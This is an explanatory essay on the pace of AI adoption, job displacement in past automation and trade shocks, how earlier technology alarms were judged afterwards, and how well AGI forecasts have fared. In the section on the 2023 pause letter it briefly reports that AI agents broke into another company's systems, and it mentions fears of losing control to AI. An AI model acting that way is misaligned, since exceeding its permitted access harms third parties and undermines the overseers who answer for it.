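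Next, people have to learn what the products are good for. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

Finally, organisations, laws and professional norms have to change, which often requires many parties to agree. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

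Faster research hardly shortens the time a technology takes to be adopted if the later steps take much longer. Suppose it takes two years to develop new methods, two to turn them into products, six for people to learn to use them and fifteen for institutions to change. Doubling the speed of research would cut the total from 25 years to 24. AI may also speed up parts of a job that were not causing delays. If lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as many documents, the case may not end any sooner.

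ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, a figure supporters of rapid change often cite. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these were curious early users, and that reaching 200 million apparently took another year. A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still have to change how they work.

Critics reply that AI, unlike electricity, arrives over the internet on machines people already own, so nobody has to wait for power lines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has probably made adoption slightly faster. The history of computers gives reason not to expect a much larger effect. David found that computers' share of the services of American business equipment grew by about 26 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997, almost exactly the rate at which motors on the factory floor had spread between 1899 and 1914.

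A more serious objection is that AI could do the adapting itself. Unlike a dynamo, which could not redesign a factory, a sufficiently capable AI agent could read a firm's documents, learn its procedures and write the software that connects its departments. A new company could also build its whole business around such agents and take customers from older firms that had not changed. In the invented example, an AI that halved the time for every step would cut the total to twelve and a half years. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, disputes the original essay's measures of adoption and adds that even slow change could be unlike anything earlier technologies brought.

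Narayanan and Kapoor respond that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so better systems cannot remove them. This argument is convincing for medicine, where regulators, insurers and courts all have a say, but less so for software or advertising, where a firm can change its methods without outside approval.

Their position on recursive self-improvement has become more cautious. In the 2025 guide they wrote that it would not lead to superintelligence because of these outside limits, though they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieved it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement, but still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. On 10 November, in *The missing quadrant in responses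 to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study the prospects of self-improvement, among other subjects. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace, and Narayanan said in a 2026 interview with Persuasion that the main effects would take decades.

### How much businesses use AI

The best measure of AI adoption by American businesses is a Census Bureau survey that asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. Its results from before and after November 2025 are not comparable because the survey used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about AI in "any of its business functions", a broader question (Federal Reserve, 2026).

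On the new survey question, 18 per cent of firms reported using AI in late 2025. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a range of 17 to 20 per cent from December to early May. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports a rise from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months. That is close to what firms had planned. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, recorded an expected rate of 22 per cent within six months.

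Other ways of counting give very different answers:

| Measure (United States) | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any function, mid-2026 | 22% |
| Firms using AI, weighted by number of employees, around the end of 2025 | 32% |
| People using generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI, earlier estimate | 0.5–3.5% |

The weighted share of firms is higher because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports the 41 per cent figure, which comes from a survey of individuals. The estimate of working hours, from Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, is older than the other figures, so the share of hours has probably risen since. People can argue that adoption is fast by citing the number of users, or slow by citing the hours.

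If the share of firms using AI follows an S-curve towards 100 per cent at its recent pace, half will use it by about the end of 2029. Rounding in the survey figures alone could move that date to early 2029 or early 2031, and the share may level off well below 100 per cent. Many of those firms will use AI only lightly, as factories at first used electric motors without changing their layout.

Evidence on output shows that gains from AI shrink between the individual task and the customer. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. Some releases may have become larger or better, which counting them would not show. But people still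 have to review and test new code, and users have limited time for new programs.

Profits show a similar gap. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This fits the J-curve, in which companies pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it, but it also fits the view that agents are not yet worth their cost. The measure also counts small and large effects equally, so the average effect could have grown while the share stayed the same.

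None of these figures is a good guide to capability. Adoption could keep rising for years after models stopped improving, as firms learned to use the ones they had, and the number of firms using models might barely change for months after they became twice as capable. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that interest in their essay surged after the disappointing launch of GPT-5. They thought the readers who turned to it then had misunderstood it, because their argument does not depend on a plateau in capability.

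### Who recovers and who does not

Slow adoption gives society time to adjust, but the people whose jobs disappear may not benefit. The American telephone company AT&T began replacing its operators with mechanical switches in the late 1910s and took about sixty years to finish, although inventors had devised automatic switching before 1900. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that the manual switchboard was tied to nearly every other part of the business, so the company had to change those parts too.

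In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that replaced telephone operators with mechanical switching at different times between 1920 and 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. These jobs had made up about 2 per cent of young women's employment. Later groups of young women were just as likely to have jobs as before, because offices hired more secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. But women who were already operators when their city switched were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

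Imports can remove demand for particular kinds of work much as machines do. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that competition from Chinese imports caused about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Growth in these imports levelled off around 2010, but in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), the same economists found that the competition was still reducing employment rates and incomes in the worst-affected regions in 2019.

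The losses were also large for individuals. In a 2014 study with Jae Song, the three economists compared workers in heavily exposed industries with similar workers in lightly exposed ones. Between 1992 and 2007, those in the heavily exposed industries earned almost half a year's pay less in total than the others. *Places versus People* (2025), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues, found that the number of jobs in the affected regions had more than recovered by 2019. Young people and immigrants filled most of the new jobs, which were largely in services, and few former factory workers moved into them.

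These two cases don't show how often societies adjust well to rapid change, and nobody has a complete count. In both cases, though, much of the recovery came from people who started work after the change began. Average outcomes can also recover slowly. During the Industrial Revolution, British wages stagnated for about half a century while industry advanced, which economic historians call "Engels' pause".

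AI could be harder to adjust to than automatic switching was. Telephone operators lost their jobs city by city, at a time when other employers wanted more clerical workers. An AI system that can do office work of all kinds could reduce demand for operators, secretaries and bookkeepers at once, leaving fewer jobs for displaced workers to move into. If adoption stays as gradual as the Census figures suggest, young people will have time to choose other careers. National employment might then fall very little, and many people would conclude that the warnings about jobs had been overblown, even if workers in the affected occupations were still worse off a decade later.

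## How earlier alarms were judged afterwards

Some warnings about new technology deserve their reputation for turning out wrong, but that reputation rests mostly on a few famous examples. Researchers have seldom checked how many supposed false alarms were actually false.

### How many false alarms were really false

The nearest thing to a count of false alarms comes from health and the environment. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of regulating dangers that did not exist. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning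 at least 67 per cent, that the risk was absent.

Only four of the 88 cases were judged to be false alarms that had led to government action. The American government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease, and was slow to allow the irradiation of food. About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including the health effects of mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, or cases in which critics had looked at only one of several risks.

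Four out of 88 is less than 5 per cent, but this is not the share of all alarms that prove false. Hansen and Tickner began with alarms that somebody had already called false, and took most of them from a handful of books and articles. Their definition also excludes false alarms that governments ignored, such as the scare that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout. If all the unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, the share would rise to more than a third.

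Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figures support only the narrower conclusion that people who call an alarm false are often wrong or premature. The figures are a weak guide to AI, because researchers who study a chemical or a vaccine can often measure exposure and count the people who fall ill.

Alarms about new media have a worse reputation. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, found nearly identical worries about comic books, television, video games and social media. She describes a four-stage cycle. The public becomes worried about a new technology, and politicians turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because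 they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology. Before they can offer useful advice, another technology arrives and the cycle begins again.

The preprint *Avoiding Irrelevance* goes further and claims that history has repeatedly shown early fears of this kind to be overinflated. Orben's history does not establish that. In her account, research did not calm the concern in any of these cases, and people moved on to the next technology. Parents stopped worrying about radio without waiting for a study to show it was harmless. The fact that an alarm faded is therefore poor evidence that it was wrong.

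Past alarms are easier to compare if we ask whether the danger was real and whether people acted on the warning. The answers differ across four well-known cases.

### The automation alarm of 1964

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson on 22 March 1964. It warned of "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, which it expected to produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Most people get the money to buy goods by working, so the committee feared that a permanent jobless class would be unable to buy what the machines produced. It asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

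The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had figures to support its case. Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the post-war average. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent throughout the decade, and the committee estimated that over eight million people wanted work, twice the official count. It also argued that the government had been unable to raise demand fast enough to employ everyone and would find this harder every year.

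Congress cut taxes early in 1964 to increase spending. In August it set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, although the economy was by then booming, according to The New York Review of Books. According to Conversable Economist (2014), unemployment was about 5 per cent that month and had fallen to 3.8 per cent by February 1966, when the commission published *Technology and the American Economy* (1966).

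The commission agreed that technology was advancing faster than before but found no sharp break and expected none in the next decade. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 per cent a year since 1947. Excluding farming, the rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The commission blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand. It calculated that unemployment would not have risen between 1953 and 1960 if the economy had grown by 0.4 percentage points more each year.

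The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", but it also took seriously the people who lost those jobs. Employment in coal mining had fallen by 46 per cent in seven years, and some mining regions had still not recovered. The commission recommended that the government act as an employer of last resort and set a minimum income for families, which was fairly close to what the alarmed committee wanted. Five of the 14 members, including three union leaders, complained that the report lacked urgency. Two others thought it gave technology too little credit.

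Economists now usually treat the episode as a false alarm. The central prediction failed within two years because demand rose and employers hired. American productivity growth then slowed in the 1970s, when the committee had expected it to speed up. But the alarm was proved wrong so quickly partly because of the tax cut. Without it, unemployment might have stayed high for several more years, and the committee's diagnosis would have looked better than it was.

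### Computers, ozone and famine

The year 2000 problem arose because programmers had stored years as two digits to save computer memory. Many programs would therefore read the year 2000 as 1900 and might then miscalculate or stop. Engineers feared failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control. Companies and governments spent several years finding and correcting the affected programs. The US Department of Commerce estimated the cost at about $100 billion for the United States alone.

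Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. American military officials temporarily lost information from some spy satellites, and an English hospital laboratory gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. Many people concluded that the danger from the Y2K computer bug had been a myth or that consultants had exaggerated it for money.

Countries that spent little on fixing the Y2K bug are the sceptics' best evidence. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and did far less than the United States or Britain, yet they had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin added that many small businesses and schools in richer countries also did little and suffered no great harm. They could wait for something to break and then repair it.

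The comparison is imperfect because the countries that prepared late got part of their protection from others. Software companies sold corrected versions of their products worldwide, and late starters could copy methods that American and British engineers had already tested. Some of these countries also relied less on computers. The fault was real, since programmers found it in systems that would have failed. A fair judgement is that repairing the most important systems was worthwhile, but that much of the spending on less important ones achieved little.

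The alarm over the ozone layer has held up much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers disputed the theory for years. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and eventually ended nearly all production of the gases.

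Ozone has begun to recover. A United Nations-backed assessment in 2022 projected that it would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. NASA scientists simulated what would have happened if production of ozone-depleting gases had kept growing, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. People rarely call this alarm overblown, partly because there is direct evidence as well as the simulation. Scientists observed the damage begin, identified the chlorine that caused it, and measured the chlorine's decline after production of the gases stopped.

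The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He doubted that India would ever grow enough food for itself. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed millions over the next two decades, not hundreds of millions. India's wheat harvest rose by more than half between 1965 and 1970, and within about a decade the country was growing roughly enough grain for its needs.

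New varieties of wheat and rice, together with fertiliser and irrigation, made most of the difference. Farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the new wheat when Ehrlich's book came out, and the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had been working on it since the 1940s. Ehrlich had said it was too late to prevent mass starvation, so the success of the new crops counts against his forecast, although his defenders can point out that Borlaug also feared population growth and saw the crops as a way to buy time. Fear of overpopulation also did harm. During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, officials sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure.

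| Alarm | Was the danger real? | Did people act? | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, 1964 | Yes for some workers, but not as permanent mass unemployment | Yes, with tax cuts aimed at weak demand | False alarm |
| Year 2000 problem | Yes, though its extent is disputed | Yes, but unevenly | Disputed |
| Ozone depletion | Yes | Yes, worldwide | Sound alarm |
| Famine, 1968 | Hunger was real, but not on the scale forecast | Yes, mostly before the warning | Failed forecast |

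Both failed forecasts relied on a trend and the assumption that nothing could offset it. Ehrlich underestimated how much farmers and plant breeders could increase food production, and the automation committee underestimated how many workers employers would want once customers had more money to spend.

### Why a quiet outcome misleads

Later judgments of the year 2000 problem illustrate the preparedness paradox. When precautions prevent a disaster, people see only that no disaster happened and conclude that the precautions were unnecessary. More effective precautions make this impression stronger. But bad forecasters can always use the same reasoning to claim that their warnings prevented the harm. To tell whether a warning prevented harm or was wrong, researchers can look for places that took no precautions or for direct evidence of the danger.

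In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Experts believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to have everyone vaccinated, and about 40 million of the 200 million Americans received the vaccine before officials halted the programme after finding an increased risk of a rare nerve disease among those vaccinated.

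The virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, even in countries without a vaccination programme, so the alarm was false and the vaccine cannot be credited with preventing an epidemic. Hansen and Tickner still think it far from obvious that the decision was wrong, given what the experts knew in March 1976. They are more critical of how it was made. One adviser had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

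Most people find it hard to judge a decision by what was known at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1975 in experiments described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003. His subjects, mostly Israeli students, read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. The other groups also read a final sentence stating that one of the four had happened, a different one for each group.

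In Fischhoff's study, learning an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who did not know how one war ended gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Fischhoff asked a second set of students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. A third set guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, with an average error of 8.7 points.

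In a related study, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict what would happen on President Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When recalling their predictions weeks or months later, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, records one success and two failures. The successful attempt, with 890 participants, found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025) found no significant difference in its main comparisons among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 across all the results pooled. The bias may therefore be weaker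 for short stories about strangers than Fischhoff's figures suggest. When people judge a public alarm, politics and pride, which those stories lack, could make the bias stronger or weaker.

A separate bias tends to make people rate a decision more highly when it turns out well than when the same decision turns out badly. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, tested this effect again with 692 participants. Together, the two biases put anyone who gives a reasonable warning about an unlikely danger at a disadvantage. If the danger does not arrive, people are likely to think it never could have and that preparing for it was foolish. If it does arrive, they are likely to blame officials for missing something obvious.

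### How much a quiet outcome should change one's mind

A simple calculation shows how much people can learn when nothing bad happens. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that an alarm is sound and that there is no danger at all. If the alarm is sound, the chance of harm is 20 per cent without precautions and 2 per cent with them. If there is no danger, the chance is zero. Bayes' rule gives the observer's belief after no harm has occurred:

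belief afterwards = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the earlier belief that the alarm is sound, and h is the chance of harm if it is. If nobody took precautions, an undecided observer's belief should fall from 50 to 44 per cent, since 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) is about 0.44. If people took precautions, 0.98 replaces 0.8 and belief should fall only to 49.5 per cent.

Repeated quiet periods are more informative, provided that each carries the same independent risk:

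| Quiet periods | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the alarm, no precautions | 44% | 34% | 25% | 10% |
| Belief in the alarm, precautions each time | 49.5% | 48.5% | 47% | 45% |

Ten quiet periods are good evidence against an alarm if no precautions were taken, but hardly any evidence if they were. This is why the comparison with Italy matters so much for the year 2000 problem. If Italy had been completely unprotected, its quiet January would count as a quiet period without precautions. But Italy benefited from other countries' repairs, so its experience falls somewhere between the two cases.

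The confidence of the original warning also matters. If nobody takes precautions and no disaster follows, that counts much more against a forecaster who gave a 90 per cent chance of disaster than against one who gave 20 per cent. Someone who had thought the more confident warning 50 per cent likely to be right should now think it 9 per cent likely. Ehrlich was nearly certain of his prediction and gave a date, so the 1970s were a severe test of it. Most public warnings are vaguer and rarely include a probability, which makes them harder to refute and less useful.

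### Two AI warnings old enough to judge

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. The company released only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

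The case that this alarm was overblown is strong. GPT-2 often repeated itself or became incoherent, and critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Two graduate students had already built and published a model of similar size that August. No wave of machine-written propaganda followed either release. Few precautions remained once the full model was freely available, so the absence of such a wave is fairly good evidence that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous.

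OpenAI's defenders reply that the company was also practising for more capable models. People did later use language models for the purposes OpenAI had listed. In May 2024 the company reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models, with links to Russia, China, Iran and Israel. It found no sign that the models had substantially enlarged these operations' audiences, which partly supports the sceptics. OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse, but it gave the warning years early and probably overstated what the first model could do. Like storing the swine flu vaccine, the staged release was a precaution that gave people time to learn more. It had little downside, mainly a nine-month wait for outside researchers.

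The second warning came with a much bigger request. In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. They asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines take over all jobs and flood the news with falsehoods. No leading company announced a pause in response.

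People who think the letter was overblown can point out that companies have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4, that hundreds of millions of people have used them, and that neither mass unemployment nor a loss of control over civilisation followed. Within days of the letter's publication, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers objected that it exaggerated what AI could do and distracted readers from harm that AI systems were already causing.

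The case that the letter was early rests on its signatories' argument that companies were racing to build systems nobody could reliably understand or control, and that safety work needed time to catch up. They did not predict a catastrophe within six months. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its own training after its agents had broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic's chief executive asked for legal speed limits. Both had come to accept part of the letter's argument. But a break-in is far less serious than the loss of civilisation, and agreement among company heads does not prove that the larger danger is real.

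Some precautions did follow the letter. Companies tested models for dangerous abilities before release, and Britain and the United States set up government institutes to evaluate them. These precautions put the letter somewhere between the two rows of the table, though nobody can say how much harm they prevented.

Most of the danger the signatories described also lay with systems that did not yet exist. If a sound alarm implied only a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe by late 2026, then reaching that date without one should lower an undecided observer's belief that the alarm was sound from 50 to about 49 per cent, whether or not anyone took precautions. So the letter is hard to vindicate or refute so far. Its defenders can keep calling it early for as long as nothing happens, but that defence will mean more if they say which systems they consider dangerous and how many years with those systems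 and without a catastrophe would change their minds.

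## What forecasters say and how well they have done

Forecasts that name a kind of system and a year can be checked later. For AI that outperforms human experts at most mental work, forecasters' central estimates range from about 2028 to 2050. The range is partly due to forecasters predicting different events. The rest is real disagreement, and their past forecasts do little to settle it.

### Current dates and what they refer to

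The AI Futures Project gives some of the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

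The group used several methods to estimate when the AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 if AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, and a later median if the factor in May was only 1.2. The methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on data from one company.

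The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). In April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms professionals in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

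Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80 per cent likely. An expert with these views would give AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and would put the date for even odds some years later.

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024. Their median forecast for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. In July 2026, the community forecast on the website Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI that passes a fixed list of tests, and October 2032 for a stronger version that must also assemble a model car.

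In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gave dates for several milestones. Two of the milestones use Cotra's idea of "parity", the point at which an employer would do better to fire everyone in a field than to go back to the AI of 2020.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researcher better than the best human team | 2027 |
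| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including a robotics test | October 2032 |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Parity in warfare and in all industries that support AI | Late 2034 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
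| AI experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The same person can give dates several years apart for different milestones. Greenblatt's two dates in the table are almost four years apart because the later milestone requires AI to run mines and factories. The two Metaculus dates are about four years apart for a similar reason.

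The wording of a question can matter even more. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better than people was 2047. The median for full automation of all human jobs was 2116, which a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites as evidence against early dates. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view on either question.

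Definitions do not explain the largest disagreement, a gap of more than 20 years. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts before 2028. Their standard is in most respects harder to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's, which requires AI to beat only the top tenth of professionals but adds a limit on cost. If both groups used the same definition, the gap would probably widen. Part of the gap comes from timing, because the institute's panel answered months before METR published its findings on Anthropic. AI Futures also leaves out a deliberate slowdown, which makes its dates earlier.

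A forecaster can expect AGI to arrive early and still expect a fairly ordinary economy for some years afterwards. The blog post *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a survey in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public to consider slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the moderate case, respondents expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual economic growth. Even in the rapid case, only people from the AI industry expected growth above 4 per cent a year.

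### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Later forecasts had the same fault. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and other people's forecasts with the results. He had joined the institute's panel in August 2025, and his forecasts for the two benchmarks in the table were higher than most.

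| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

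The largest error was about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated it, but Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. He had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

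He offers two explanations for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. He also misread percentages. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test is about as large an improvement as a rise from 10 to 20, because each roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem. If those odds double at a steady rate, a score of 2 per cent rises to only about 8 per cent after two doublings but to 57 per cent after six, so extending the early scores in a straight line misses most of the rise.

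The same forecasters did much better on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none. Todd's median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. The record therefore suggests that experts underestimate AI's test scores, but not that they underestimate everything about AI.

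### Forecasts that were too fast

A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent public predictions. By September, five had been settled, and only one, the gold medal in mathematics, had come true. The other four were too optimistic about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, and Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Amodei expected AI to write 90 per cent of code, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

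Five cases are too few for a success rate, and the site deliberately collects the boldest claims. Such claims attract attention because they are unlikely, so they should fail more often than a panel's median answer. Some also miss by less than the site's verdict suggests. Anthropic said AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, so Amodei's forecast was mainly late rather than wrong at his own company. Todd found that company leaders were generally a little too optimistic, and that things they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

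*AI 2027* is harder to grade because it makes many specific claims. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the writers wanted to think events through in detail, although vaguer statements would have been more likely to come true. A story with ten independent steps, each 90 per cent likely, has a 35 per cent chance of being right throughout. The scenario's timing was also close to what its writers considered the single most likely, which is earlier than the median because AI could arrive decades later than that but only a few years earlier.

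In February 2026, the writers judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in their scenario and moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Their August update put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. The scenario has superintelligence by early 2028. At two-thirds of the scenario's pace, it would come in the spring of 2029, and at 70 to 90 per cent, between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029. These dates are rough, because the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027 and the writers have graded only its slower opening.

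A single percentage also hides errors in both directions. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, but Anthropic's was already around $65 billion. METR's figures imply an AI-driven speed-up in research about five months ahead of the scenario. However, Naam found that the tasks AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than in the scenario. *AI 2027* has done well on revenue and on AI's help with research, but badly on how much work people can hand over to AI.

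### How one forecaster changed his mind

Greenblatt has published his reasons and probabilities at each stage, so his errors are unusually easy to study. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would be able to do all AI research by the start of 2029. He thought the leading models might handle eight-hour tasks by that summer, but in August GPT-5 could handle tasks of little more than two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability for the start of 2029 to about 15 per cent, and for the start of 2033 from 50 to 45 per cent.

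He also expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Using its revised suite of tasks, METR later estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about three and a half hours. Doubling at his predicted pace from there would give roughly seven and a half hours for a model released in February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours. The difference is within the error range, but several strong models in a row persuaded him that he had become too cautious. By March 2026 he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26 per cent, almost exactly his original estimate.

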